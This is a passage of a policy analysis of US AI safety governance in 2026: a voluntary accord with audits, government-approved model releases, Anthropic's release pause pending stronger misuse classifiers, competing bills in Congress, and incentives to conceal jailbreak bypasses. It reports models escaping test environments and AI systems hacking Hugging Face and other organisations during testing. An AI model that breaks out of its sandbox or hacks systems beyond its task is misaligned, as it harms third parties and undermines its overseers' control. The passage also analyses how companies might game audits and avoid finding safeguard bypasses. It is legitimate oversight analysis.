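None of the four layers mentions jailbreaks or specifies how well a safeguard must resist attack. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company defines the intended operation. If a company designed a classifier to stop 90% of harmful requests and it did, an auditor could report that it was operating as intended, even if a persistent attacker could get past it within an hour.

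The accord is stricter about what models do by themselves. Companies are to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, this allows no exceptions, but it is much more realistic than the demand officials made about Fable 5, because it concerns actions that a company can monitor and stop. It is still not easy to meet. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

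According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the accord has no legal weight, and its text says that companies "should" set up the four layers. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. Endorsing outside auditors was still a change for the administration. Eastland reports that Sacks had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience".

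On December 3, the White House announced that each company is to form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report published by CNA. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each board committee is to meet and review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are due. Each company also picks and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be less strict than its competitors. A common test, run by CAISI or agreed among the auditors, would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor.

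### Licensing or ordinary caution

After officials intervened over GPT-5.6, The Decoder reported fears of a "de facto licensing regime", in which a company may not sell a model until officials approve. Good evidence supports this view. Officials had already forced a competitor's model offline when they made their request to OpenAI, so the company had reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. Officials then approved the customers one by one, and a cabinet secretary told the company to wait for more agencies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

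One counterargument is that careful companies release powerful models in stages anyway. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, two months before the June order, and the restricted phase of GPT-5.6 was supposed to last only a few weeks. In the autumn, the companies themselves also made the main decisions to hold models back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. That would hardly have been possible if officials had spent a full 30 days on each model in turn.

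This is a good explanation of why GPT-5.6 had a preview, but it doesn't explain why the government chose who took part. A cautious company picks its own first users and can add more freely. OpenAI needed government approval for each one, so for those weeks it was effectively selling GPT-5.6 under a licence. The case for describing later releases this way is weaker, because the August framework is confidential and outsiders can't tell what would happen to a company that declined to submit a model.

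In June, the informal arrangement was in one way worse for developers than a real licence, because a licence holder usually knows the criteria and can rely on the approval. Anthropic reportedly heard no objection to Fable 5's release and still lost the model within days.

### Anthropic's own release condition

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. One was delaying the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that staff will use the six weeks to work on safety and on computing systems that protect weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied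 with its progress by January.

The pause in releases is separate and has no end date. Amodei's reason, as quoted by CyberScoop, is that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic is to resume general release of new frontier models when it has improved the classifiers. In the quoted statement, Amodei does not say how much better they must be, which tests they must pass or who will check.

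This resembles what officials wanted in June, because the public cannot have the model until its safeguards are good enough. It is still a much weaker condition than the one WIRED reported. Anthropic's standard rises with a model's abilities but doesn't require perfection, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". Anthropic also decides for itself whether its safeguards meet the standard. The pause applies only to new models, so Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, can stay on sale even if someone finds a bypass.

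In June, Anthropic argued that the government's standard would essentially halt all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. Five months later, Anthropic halted general release of its own frontier models under its own, lower standard. An achievable demand can still keep a model off the market if it rises faster than the safeguards improve, which can easily happen when each new model is much better at hacking than the last.

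Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had met its condition if the company expressed it as a testing promise. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by expert testers. It could now state how many days the classifiers must withstand for a more capable model, for single questions as well as complete attacks, and let UK AISI or CAISI confirm the result. The evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture could help, since CyberScoop reports that they now have "employee-like access" inside the company. But TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators everything this phrase suggests, partly to protect their intellectual property.

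Some critics saw the announcement as public relations. Freedom Bunker points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, describing it as protection against theft of its weights. The company then went public on November 19, eleven days before the essay. This is a fair reason to doubt that the training delay was a new sacrifice. The pause in releases is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic told investors in the same prospectus that a continuous schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier, so it loses something by stopping. For the same reason, it will be under pressure to decide that its classifiers have improved enough to resume releases.

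### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

Anthropic's condition does not bind Google or OpenAI, which is one reason Amodei wants a law. According to Freedom Bunker, he asks for mandatory tests by the government or by licensed outside organisations, with the power to block releases. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would give the government that power. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none has become law.

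| Bill | Who would test | What standard would apply | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for approval | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
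| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Block a release or order an emergency halt |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company may not release a model without approval, so an understaffed regulator would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a release may go ahead unless officials block it, so an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories. That supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress funds the testers.

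The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before public release, and even before the company used them internally. The voluntary review of June did not require such early testing, which might have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but criticise it because most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

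The power to issue emergency halts would start almost at once, so for much of that year and a half the Commerce Secretary could stop a model before the rest of the system was working. Officials in June similarly had the power to act but no agreed standard for using it. However, the draft has some limits that the June order lacked. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Officials who wanted to take Fable 5 offline would have had to argue that the bypass in Amazon's report met that description, and Anthropic could have answered with its comparison of other models.

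It is less clear whom Anthropic could have given that answer to. The sponsors promise "due process" but do not explain in their announcement how a developer could challenge an order. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover appeals under any of the three bills. An appeal that takes six months is of little use to a company whose model may be out of date by then. A workable appeal process would need a deadline of days, a judge or panel that can see classified evidence, and a rule that the order lapses if officials produce no evidence.

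If the government writes the standards under the SAFE AI Act, officials could again try to require safeguards that cannot be bypassed. Congress could prevent this by allowing only standards that testers can check and that at least one useful model could meet.

Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass a narrower bill before the end of the year. His AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill might well not have applied to Fable 5. It excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests, and Amazon's researchers seem to have found the bypass in such a test. It also covers only systems that earned their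 operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, Fable 5 could not have qualified, because it had been on sale for only three days.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the chances of a law, and the SAFE AI Act also has a Republican sponsor. But Trump could veto a bill. He has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Until a law passes, companies and officials will have to work with the confidential framework, the accord and whatever export powers the Commerce Department chooses to use again.

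### Whether strict demands lead developers to hide bypasses

All of these arrangements work better if developers look for bypasses and report them. A demand that no bypass exist discourages both. Suppose a company finds a bypass that it can repair quietly in two weeks, and there is a 10% chance that someone else will report it first. If officials withdraw any model with a known bypass, and withdrawal costs the company $100 million, then reporting the bypass costs $100 million for certain, while staying silent costs an expected $10 million.

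A penalty for concealment could change this, but it would have to be very large. If p is the chance that an outsider reports the bypass and L is the cost of withdrawal, a penalty F makes silence the more expensive choice only when

F > L × (1 − p)/p.

With the numbers above, F would have to exceed $900 million. New York's amended RAISE Act, by comparison, caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

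The calculation assumes that the company already knows about the bypass. A company that expects to lose the model if testers find a bypass may prefer not to know, and could give them less time or easier tasks. Officials would then see fewer reported bypasses and might conclude that the safeguards had improved.

However, a strict demand gives a developer a strong reason to search for bypasses before release, when a repair would only delay the launch. It also gives competitors a reason to search for bypasses and report them, as Amazon did in June. If rivals raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the necessary penalty in the example falls from $900 million to $100 million. But a company that can get a competitor's model withdrawn has a reason to exaggerate its findings, so officials would need to reproduce each reported bypass before acting on it.

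Disclosures from the past summer suggest that companies respond to more than penalties. After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU. These were accidents in testing, not jailbreaks, and no rule threatened to take Claude or Gemini offline.

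Companies can also satisfy the rule while revealing little. TheZvi argues that any developer could game a required risk report, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and has another that it really uses. Audits help only if the auditor can see the underlying tests, including the ones that went badly.

In October, the administration's AI task force said it would develop protocols for laboratories to report security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. Developers will probably watch what happens to the first company that files an embarrassing report. The task force could reassure them by letting a model stay on sale while its developer fixes a bypass it reported itself, except in the most severe cases. In the example above, reporting would then cost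 the company almost nothing, while silence would still cost an average of $10 million, even without a penalty.
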